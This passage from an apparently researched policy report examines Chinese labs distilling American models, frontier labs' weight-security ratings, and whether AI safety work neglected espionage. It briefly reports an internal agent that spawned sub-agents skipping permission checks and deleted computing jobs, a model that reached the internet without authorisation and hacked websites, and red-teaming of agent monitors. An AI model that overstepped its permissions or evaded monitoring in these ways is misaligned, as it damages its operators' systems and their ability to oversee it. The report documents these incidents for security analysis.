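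The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker accusation than saying that Beijing ordered the campaigns or paid for them, since a government may know what its companies are doing and not intervene.

In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those two American models came out in the second half of 2025, so they can't have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January of that year. Of the other models listed, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1, and some others could have contributed to later versions of R1 or V3.

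The advisory's error about dates weakens its account of R1 but doesn't clear DeepSeek, because there is separate evidence of earlier copying. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect answers automatically.

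### What Anthropic counted

Later in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for individual companies, which Anthropic had identified "with high confidence". An exchange is one request and the model's reply. Each daily average in the table is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
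|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly 12 times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase. DeepSeek sent requests at about half Alibaba's average rate during the two weeks that Anthropic counted, a much smaller gap than the one between their totals.

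Not all of the exchanges were training data. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research systems. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up a reselling service through a shell company. It gave no totals for either company.

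Anthropic names seven companies and the agencies name six, with five on both lists. Anthropic's list adds Xiaomi and SenseTime and omits StepFun. Small differences are natural because Anthropic sees only the traffic to its own models. The overlap may not be independent confirmation, since the agencies could have relied on information from the labs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and gains if Washington restricts them, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its figures.

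Some details Anthropic reported fit badly with a campaign under close state control. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One request came from a user whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The user was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted individual, including views from cameras outside military facilities.

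DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. Chinese companies were sending sensitive government data to an American competitor. Beijing may have known about distillation in general, but it is hard to believe that it knowingly approved these transfers.

### Why guarding the weights does not stop distillation

A lab could meet RAND's highest security level and still have its model's abilities copied through distillation. Even if the weights sit in a fortified data centre and no employee can copy them, a customer can send the model a difficult programming problem and receive a worked solution. With millions of such solutions, a developer can train another model to produce similar ones. The only certain way to prevent this is to stop selling the model's answers, which would end the lab's business.

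The result is an imitation that may be worse than the original at anything the examples didn't cover, but it can still be very useful. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation could greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. A distilled model could also help its user acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when few of the examples dealt with those subjects. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the new model.

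Labs therefore need other defences, such as checking customers' identities, looking for unusual patterns of use and banning suspicious accounts. They can also hide the model's detailed reasoning, the most valuable part for training, and show only a summary. The agencies advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the stolen examples are less useful. The agencies also want labs and cloud companies to share what they detect, because the distillers spread their requests across several providers.

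These measures make copying harder but don't stop it. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned one set of fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing nearly 5,000 in the first. Companies in China can also buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which mix requests from many customers.

Restrictions on the model itself seem to work better. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards on both weaker. Anthropic had built the Fable safeguards to prevent misuse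 of the model for cyberattacks, but in this case they also protected its technology from a Chinese competitor.

Successfully blocking distillation gives distillers more reason to steal a model's weights, because they can no longer learn much from its public answers. A security blogger's reading of the Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's warning that stealing weights becomes more attractive as other routes close. Labs that get better at blocking distillation will therefore also need to protect their weights better.

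### How much distillation explains

The American advisory calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique. The agencies object that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use and got around their geographic restrictions to do it. Anthropic adds that the resellers used false identities and stolen payment cards. Just Security acknowledges a charge that the American labs are hypocritical, because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

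Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, which implies that the companies would have made much less progress without it. Just Security also cites more cautious views. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said it may partly explain how Chinese labs approach American performance with far less computing power. These views are compatible, because distillation could be the largest of several causes.

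Only the Chinese companies could measure the effect, because it would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American answers and comparing the results. Anthropic has run a partial version by training basic models on records of Claude's work. The models clearly improved at coding and hacking, though by less when Anthropic applied its defences. This shows that the method works, but Chinese companies start from different models and combine the answers with their own data and techniques. Just Security wants the American government to impose sanctions on the companies, but it also considers the benefit hard to measure from outside.

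The same article proposes exempting dialogues on AI safety and risk from the first of these sanctions, so that punishing the companies doesn't end legitimate cooperation. So at least some people who want a harder response to Chinese copying don't see safety talks as part of the problem.

### What the gap can show

Successful spies leave few public traces, so some people look for signs of theft in how closely Chinese models trail American ones. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months, and McGuire estimated eight months for 2026.

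If methods improve at Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a seven-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about twice the computing power, which limits what China could still gain by stealing them. But the lead might be small because spies have already taken the most important secrets, and it's impossible to tell from its size alone whether they have.

The gap depends on computing capacity as well as methods. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. With about a fifth of the US capacity, one might expect China to be more than seven months behind. Chinese developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by concentrating their chips on fewer projects or by using smuggled ones.

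Several other explanations predict a gap of a few months:

- Theft. A company that receives stolen methods still has to train a model with them, which takes time.
- Distillation. A developer can start copying a public model's answers only after its release, so the imitation comes out some months later.
- Published research. Papers and departing employees spread American methods within months, without any crime.
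- Independent skill. Good engineers who work on the same problems with fewer chips may find the same solutions slightly later.

These causes can also combine, since a Chinese company might read American papers, distil an American model and make its own discoveries for the same release. If a seven-month gap is about as likely without theft as with it, the gap is little evidence of whether theft occurred.

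Evidence about particular models is more informative than the size of the gap. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, so distillation probably explains part of that model's ability.

The scale of the copying is also weak evidence that these companies did not have Claude's weights. A company that could run Claude on its own machines would have had little reason to collect the model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service that didn't share the weights with them.

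Unreleased models make all these comparisons less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed to "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. It scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, a lead he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. He suspects the index understates the difference between the two models.

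If the best American model were always one month ahead of the best public one, a seven-month gap between public models would really be eight, and the factor of 2 would become about 2.2. A lab that held back a much better model for its own research could have a far larger lead than public tests show. Chinese companies may be holding back models too.

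## How the labs' defences have been rated

A security rating tries to judge how strong an attacker a lab could keep out. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

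### The December ratings

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has closely examined both companies' security, was harsher. "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," she told the newspaper, adding that this was far below what a lab needs against a state like China. She said she and others had been warning about the problem for years.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between the dangers the labs describe and the money they spend on cybersecurity. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her career makes her a good judge of what an intelligence agency can do. Her reported remarks were about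 the labs' spending and duties, and she did not give either company a security level.

A lab that fully met SL3 would still be open to routine state operations, which only SL4 is meant to stop. Faisal and Mehta both write that the labs' present defences may be enough against criminals. That is true of a lab that fully meets SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but if Rosen is right, both companies do not fully meet it.

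Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. In Faisal's account, Anthropic objected to the method but did not offer a higher rating of its own. EconoTimes credits RAND only with writing the standards, so Anthropic's complaint is the clearest public sign that RAND also did the rating. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. The ratings depend on two anonymous people, but Rosen's agreement under her own name makes them more credible than the anonymous claims of routine theft that investigators had collected earlier.

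On December 2, earlier in the week the story appeared, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects money and state secrets. American officials said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site ynet. A foreign intelligence service would still want those discoveries, and the December ratings are a poor guide to whether it could get them because they cover only model weights. A mathematical method might fit in a short document that the lab guards much less closely.

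Rosen said that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive material. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anthropic's staff heavily use its most capable models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding, running AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If those models ran only on isolated machines that few people could use, much of that work would slow or stop. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs, since a company cannot easily prepare for attacks that only intelligence agencies know about.

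### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's own documents support much of Rosen's judgement. The company protects its more capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is part of Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3.

Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. It designed its ASL-3 security to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are state attackers who can string together new "zero-days", software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger Faisal notes that Anthropic says no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers, and that it is investing heavily to be able to do so.

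Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first in the series, has a more exact list of the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising insiders
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process model weights.

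A Chinese operation aimed at Claude's weights would fall under the exclusion for state-sponsored programmes. In another appendix, Anthropic describes ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. That description would also exclude a state campaign aimed at many companies at once.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. A footnote applies it to any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer can qualify. Linwei Ding took Google's designs with a notes app because his job let him open the files. ASL-3 would not cover theft by an Anthropic employee with comparable access to the weights.

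RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop an employee with real access. Anthropic's stated aim leaves that threat out of scope, so on this point it falls short of SL3, which fits Rosen's view that the company is "not even fully" there. Some of Anthropic's controls would still hinder a dishonest engineer, but the company doesn't claim that they would be enough.

Anthropic excluded nearly the same attackers in February and August. In its February appendix on weight security, it wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", and discussed only its own defences. Its August statement about other developers is probably right, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, and its own weakness looks less bad if they share it.

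Anthropic also expects defence to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more targets. It also expects AI models to improve faster than defences do, making its likely attackers too capable for it to stop reliably.

Anthropic may have planned for these attackers partly because of the catastrophes it worries about most. In February it tied its ASL-3 safeguards to the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons. To reduce that risk, keeping the weights from criminals matters more than keeping them from a government that could make such weapons without Claude. Anthropic's other main categories of catastrophic risk were sabotage by AI models, automated research, and new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It warned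 that automated research could upset the balance of power between nations, but it did not treat theft by a rival state as a separate category.

This gives some support to a limited version of the neglect charge. Anthropic, a company known for its concern about AI catastrophe, designed its published safeguards mainly to counter small groups and misbehaving models, and accepted that it could not yet stop a state. But its published priorities don't show how much it spent, and it may have spent heavily on defences against states without reaching its goal. Anthropic also acknowledged the gap openly, and neither its exclusions nor the reasons it gave for them involve relations with Chinese scientists.

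### What the controls do

Anthropic lists the same ten security controls in both reports. Several make it harder to move the weights out, including a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. This works because the weights file is so large. At 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 18 days to copy out, giving the security team time to notice. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take less than half an hour. Anthropic doesn't publish its limit, so outsiders can't tell how much time the team would have. Other controls stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage that the company doesn't control.

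Most of the remaining controls make stolen passwords less useful. Employees log in with physical security keys, and only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can connect to systems that hold weights. Staff with special privileges in the cloud must prove their identity again every hour. Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations, so a hacker who steals a valid login can't simply use it from a computer in another country. Employees' computers run only approved software, and Anthropic separates its networks and monitors them centrally for unusual activity.

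A second employee must also approve any request for access to the weights, so a spy who had recruited one engineer would have to recruit or deceive another. This would have seriously hindered someone like Ding, who needed nobody's approval to copy the designs he used at work.

Anthropic has adopted the kind of measures that RAND recommended for the middle levels, but the public can't judge how well they work. In February, it marked a redaction on only the two-person rule. In August, according to the blogger, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. There is a good reason to hide the caveats, since publishing them might help a thief find weaknesses, but a hidden caveat could be anything from a minor exception to a gap that makes the control useless.

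### What outside and inside reviewers miss

A reviewer without access to a lab's systems has to rely on published documents, interviews and whatever is visible from outside. They may rate a company too low because it has good defences that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic's objection implies this happened to it, but lack of access can also make a rating too high.

In an incident described in its August report, Anthropic was not logging an employee's use of AI when the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.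 It has since added controls that would probably prevent a repeat, though its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive machines. RAND could hardly have found this gap from outside. A thief on the same machines would have had no reason to delete anything, and so might have gone unnoticed.

People inside a company can also be wrong about its defences. In February Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", relying partly on filters that block dangerous requests. But the filters were off for its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have caught. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its February risk rating upward. The Next Web considered the gap the most serious disclosure in the August report. The mistake shows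 that a company can rely on a safeguard for months while it isn't running, although these filters don't protect the weights.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour by its models. In one test, he writes, its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. He was writing about AI models, but a company that misses unusual activity by a model may also miss it by a spy.

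Independent reviewers with inside access would be better placed to rate a lab's defences than either RAND or Anthropic alone. Anthropic has allowed some review of this kind. In February and March, a staff member of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise did not test whether a Chinese intelligence service could steal the model weights.

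The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers how to select external reviewers for the company's Risk Reports and what access to give them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have asked for a review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so and thinks it should next time.

A company can pass an ordinary business security audit and still be unable to withstand a hundred specialists working for a government. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standards for such audits that companies of all kinds use to show customers that they handle data responsibly.

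Even an accurate rating would not show whether anyone had stolen the weights. Theft also depends on luck and on how many attempts a lab attracts, and a well-defended lab may attract more. Suppose each state operation has a 30 percent chance of success against one lab and 10 percent against another. If spies try once at the weaker lab and five times at the stronger one, the stronger lab has a 41 percent chance of losing its weights, compared with 30 percent for the weaker. These figures are invented, but they show why critics can't treat a level 3 rating as evidence that China already has the models. Gladstone's claim that the labs were "almost certainly" penetrated was about past theft, so the December ratings neither confirm nor contradict it.

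### Signs of progress since 2024

Other people have placed the labs on RAND's scale, though with less evidence. The table sets their estimates beside the December ratings.

| Source | Labs | Level for weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, for December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | An assumption in the forecast behind *AI 2027* |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Most AI labs | 2 to 3 | A general estimate from the safety community |
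| The newspaper's two sources, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below 3 | Security assessments, which Anthropic attributes to RAND |
| Rosen, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not fully 3 | Her study of both companies' practices |

If Dean and the newspaper's sources are both right, the two companies gained almost one level in two years. But different people made the estimates by different methods, so the labs may have improved by more or less. At a pace of one level every two years, a lab at level 3 in late 2026 would reach level 5 around the end of 2030. The later levels are probably harder to reach, because they involve new hardware and help from intelligence agencies.

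The Effective Altruism Forum post in the table warns that reaching level 5 could take massive investment and five years of research and development, whereas Dean allowed one year for the move from level 3 with the government's help. The post calls the problem tractable and argues for a partnership between companies and government, partly because companies have incentives not to spend that much. In 2024, RAND called for investment well beyond what the labs seemed likely to make, "starting today". By Neuberger's account, the labs were still spending too little two and a half years later.

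### Whether the safety-focused lab does worse

The most useful way to test the charge against the safety community is to compare labs that care a lot about AI catastrophe with labs that care less. The more safety-focused labs should have weaker defences if worrying about runaway AI draws attention away from spies, and stronger ones if the two concerns reinforce each other. Commercial pressure might also outweigh both effects, leaving the labs with similar defences.

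The December ratings fit the commercial explanation best. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made safety central to the new company's identity, yet both companies are rated at or just below level 3. Dean also gave them the same level in 2024. Neither estimate suggests that Anthropic's concern about catastrophe left it more exposed to theft than OpenAI, or clearly safer.

RAND's levels are too broad to rule out a difference between the two labs' security. The attackers that SL4 is meant to stop have ten times the people and money of those at SL3, so two labs with the same rating could still differ a lot in how much effort a theft would take. A rating of "at or just below" SL3 could also mean that one company has met SL3 and the other hasn't, although Rosen says neither has fully met it. OpenAI is a poor example of a lab that doesn't care about safety, because it has employed many safety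 researchers, including Aschenbrenner.

Commercial interests also seem to have influenced OpenAI's security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), people close to the company told the Financial Times in July 2025 that it had recently introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and tougher staff vetting. OpenAI reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1. The threat from a Chinese rival seems to have made security more urgent, and a company unconcerned about runaway AI would have had the same reason to act. Despite these changes, three researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code a year later.

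Comparing labs by their public documents can favour those that disclose less. Anthropic has described which attackers its defences can't stop, and critics can quote that admission. A lab that published nothing on the subject would give critics less to quote, even if it were easier to steal from.

A fairer test would have the same reviewers, with the same access, assess labs with very different attitudes to safety. xAI would be a useful case because its owner, Elon Musk, has said, according to Mowshowitz, that it has no safety department and that everyone there is responsible for safety. Critics would have much better evidence that safety work detracts from security if xAI reached level 4 while Anthropic stayed near level 3, but their charge would be harder to sustain if xAI scored below Anthropic.

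## Whether safety researchers and China dialogues neglected security

People in the AI safety community were warning about theft by foreign states five years before Aschenbrenner published his essays. Zabel and Muehlhauser's *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) urged readers worried about global catastrophic risks (GCR) to consider becoming security experts. Both authors worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, although they weren't writing on its behalf.

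### Warnings before June 2024

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with growing skill and resources. They feared that a malicious or careless thief might be the first to use a world-leading system, and that theft would intensify races between developers and leave too little time for alignment research and testing. The second fear is the core of Aschenbrenner's argument about lost time, and in 2019 they already called it a common view among people who had studied the subject for several years. They wrote about states in general and did not name China.

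Ladish and Heim (2022) took up the subject three years later in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Jeffrey Ladish was then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim worked on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They thought developing AGI safely would take an extraordinary effort on security, partly because a lab depends on so many laptops, cloud services and outside suppliers. They named China, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel, as a state already acting as if AI could improve its weapons and hacking tools. Their examples of earlier state hacking included a Chinese campaign against more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

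One skeptical reader asked which secrets were worth keeping, since most labs described their methods in detailed papers and other developers had quickly rebuilt systems such as GPT-3. Another, on the discussion site LessWrong, told Ladish and Heim that only a small share of the research that makes AI more capable spread through espionage. These doubts were reasonable in 2022, when rivals could learn a great deal from published papers.

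80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) ranked the field among the highest-impact careers the charity had researched. AI labs had often told the charity's staff that security jobs were very important but hard to fill. In a longer career review for the charity, Jarrah Bloomfield listed "aggressive nation states" among the likely attackers, without singling out China. Bloomfield also thought that people concerned about catastrophic risks had so far underrated many of these jobs, which gives some support to the charge of neglect.

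The wider security profession wasn't necessarily ahead of them. A commenter on Bloomfield's review recalled asking the security chief of a large technology company about the damage a leaked AI model could do. The executive's suggestions included buying insurance so that the lab wouldn't lose money.

By February 2024, Ladish had left Anthropic to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. That month he gave a talk at a conference of effective altruists, later published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He described how Chinese hackers had stolen designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from there into other companies. He expected states had already stolen model weights and important secrets from AI labs, though he didn't point to a particular theft. So some of the people whom critics accuse of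 ignoring Chinese espionage heard about it in detail four months before *Situational Awareness* came out.

RAND's work on model weights also predates the essays. RAND published an interim report in 2023, co-written by its president, Jason Matheny, and the full report in May 2024. Five of the full report's six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the security company Pattern Labs.

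The report's funders are harder to trace. RAND credits gifts from its supporters without naming the donors. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift that Matheny allocated to the centre of that name. But the foundation made this gift after an earlier one in July 2024, so neither can have paid for a report that came out that May. The two gifts show that a major funder of AI safety supported RAND's technology research soon after the report.

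This record rules out the strongest version of the charge, that safety researchers overlooked espionage until Aschenbrenner raised it. Some wrote about "state actors" where a critic would have written "China", but any lab secure against every leading cyber power would also be secure against China.

### How much work followed the warnings

Building a security team takes much more effort than writing a warning. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees in February 2018, and 16 months later it still hadn't found one. Talented candidates could earn six or seven figures and run large teams elsewhere. The foundation also worried about giving a newcomer knowledge of its grantees' weaknesses, and about grantees feeling pressure to work with anyone it hired.

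Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in 2019 that organisations working on catastrophic risks needed about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly for AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75. Even 75 is fewer than the hundred specialists RAND imagines a leading cyber power using in a single routine operation.

The best evidence for the charge comes from Anthropic. In 2022 its security team was Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. Anthropic's founders had made safety central to the company and controlled its budget, so they couldn't blame executives who didn't share their fears, as safety staff at other companies could. Ladish recalled it as a nervous time and said he had thought they were "so not on track".

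By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and the company planned to double it soon. If everyone on the team counts towards Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast, one company had probably hired as many security experts in five years as the two expected the whole field to need in ten. But a company's security team also protects customer data and office networks, and Ladish didn't say how many of these people worked on keeping model weights from foreign spies.

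Interest grew outside the labs too. In *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a career mentor in the effective altruism community wrote that people now often asked how to retrain in cybersecurity, and warned of an oversupply. More recently, a staff member of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that securing models remained neglected, while testing AI's hacking abilities and protecting critical infrastructure were relatively well supplied with money and talent. Both may be right, because a newly retrained graduate can't do the job of someone who has spent ten years defending networks against intelligence agencies.

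There is no good public count of how much money or labour the safety community gave to lab security before June 2024, compared with alignment research or policy work. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. Guest and Williams mention a 2023 survey on good practice at AI labs that included "protection against espionage", but people can endorse a practice without spending any time on it.

A proper count would need each large funder's grants sorted by subject and year, and the number of people at each lab who worked on security, on alignment and on policy. It would also need a consistent rule for classifying borderline work. Suppose a lab has 40 security staff and 50 alignment researchers, but only 10 of the security staff protect weights and research secrets. A critic could report the ratio of security staff to alignment researchers as 1 to 5, and a defender could report it as 4 to 5.

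Even a good count of grants would leave out most security spending, because labs pay for their own guards, engineers and data centres. A charity can fund training and research, but it can't afford to secure a frontier lab. Ladish guessed that reaching the top of RAND's scale would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. For a company that spends $3 billion a year, that would be $1 billion, more than 160 times Open Philanthropy's $6 million gift to RAND.

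Equal spending on security and alignment would also be a strange target. Ladish considered lab security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike alignment, it doesn't require solving new fundamental scientific problems. Charities could reasonably fund alignment research and leave companies to pay for known security measures, but only if the companies do pay. Ladish doubted that commercial incentives would get them to the highest level of security.

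A limited charge of neglect is therefore fairly well supported up to about 2022. Members of the community had identified the danger and called it serious, but few were working on it, even at the lab they had most influence over. The charge is much weaker by early 2024, although Anthropic's defences were still far from able to stop a determined state.

### What the organisers of dialogue published

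The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known meetings between Western and Chinese scientists on catastrophic risks from AI. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started them in October 2023. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, began as a project inside another nonprofit, FAR.AI, and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

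In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. Silicon UK reported that these would bar AI systems from substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by themselves, or deceiving their creators about whether they might cross another red line. A stolen model could cross the same lines after the thief removed its safeguards, so developers who take the red lines seriously also have a reason to protect their models' weights.

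IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice later that year, says that developers must demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the red lines. An American lab would therefore show its evidence to American officials and a Chinese lab to Chinese officials, and neither would have to give the other country access to its files.

Two members of the Safe AI Forum helped write *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which appeared in April 2025, with co-authors including Bengio, two RAND researchers and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. The paper suggests cooperating on common standards for securing model weights, among other subjects. For example, an outsider might confirm that a lab has suitable defences without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors check materials. The paper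 insists that each lab's specific security measures must stay confidential. It appeared after the charge of neglect had become well known, so it can't show what the organisers thought in 2023.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote about the danger of leaks earlier. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), their guide for organisers, came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened. It advises organisers to ban the sharing of technical details that could speed up AI development, to choose participants who are likely to obey the ban, and to keep discussions conceptual. It adds that organisers might leave out researchers who work directly on making frontier models more capable, unless the meeting particularly needs them.

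Guest and Williams followed in May 2024 with a list of safer subjects for "Track 2" meetings. They were concerned that participants might reveal how to build a more capable system or how capable an existing system is. The second kind of leak can happen by accident. If a lab employee mentions that the lab has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may guess that its newest model has that ability.

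Guest and Williams warned dialogue participants against exchanging detailed information about how labs secure model weights, because a rival could use it to get around the defences. Prudence may therefore explain why a dialogue's public statement contains little about lab security. To show that participants neglected the subject, critics would need to look at what those participants wrote and did elsewhere.

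### Whether dialogue displaced security work

The dates fit badly with the idea that engagement with China caused the labs' weak security. Open Philanthropy was struggling to hire a security expert in 2018 and 2019, and Anthropic had only two part-time security staff in 2022, all before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Singer notes that China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes dates only from February 2025. Some engagement did predate IDAIS, as scholars at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had already been discussing AI and international security. But Anthropic's security team grew fastest while safety dialogues with China were multiplying.

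Dialogue and security could still have competed for money, because every donor has a limited budget. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for track II diplomacy*, for example, recommends that donors fund FAR.AI because of its role in IDAIS. But the best-documented failure, Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert, came from the foundation's caution about whom to trust and a shortage of suitable candidates, which cancelling a conference in Oxford or Beijing would not have eased.

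Belief in treaties could also weaken interest in security. One reader of Ladish and Heim's post thought labs could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least their source code. The reader suspected the major powers would have to restrain one another by other means, such as treaties. Lab executives who thought this way might stop spending on defences they expected to fail. But the reader also called security important and neglected, and wanted more work on it.

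In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser saw the two kinds of work as complementary. They wrote that safe development might require trust between rival states, which security experts could help create. With the right cryptography, a country might prove how it was using its computing power without revealing anything else. Governments that can check each other's promises don't have to rely as much on goodwill, and inspections are less of a threat when they can protect their own secrets.

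Concern about leaks can also push organisers towards security. Guest and colleagues pointed out that a lab may refuse to let its staff attend if it expects them to give away valuable methods. Organisers who want frontier lab staff to attend therefore have a practical reason to set strict rules.

Sensitivity about China could still have affected a security decision, but critics have not published an internal message, a rejected budget or a witness account linking such a decision to engagement with China.

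### Whether dialogue leaks know-how

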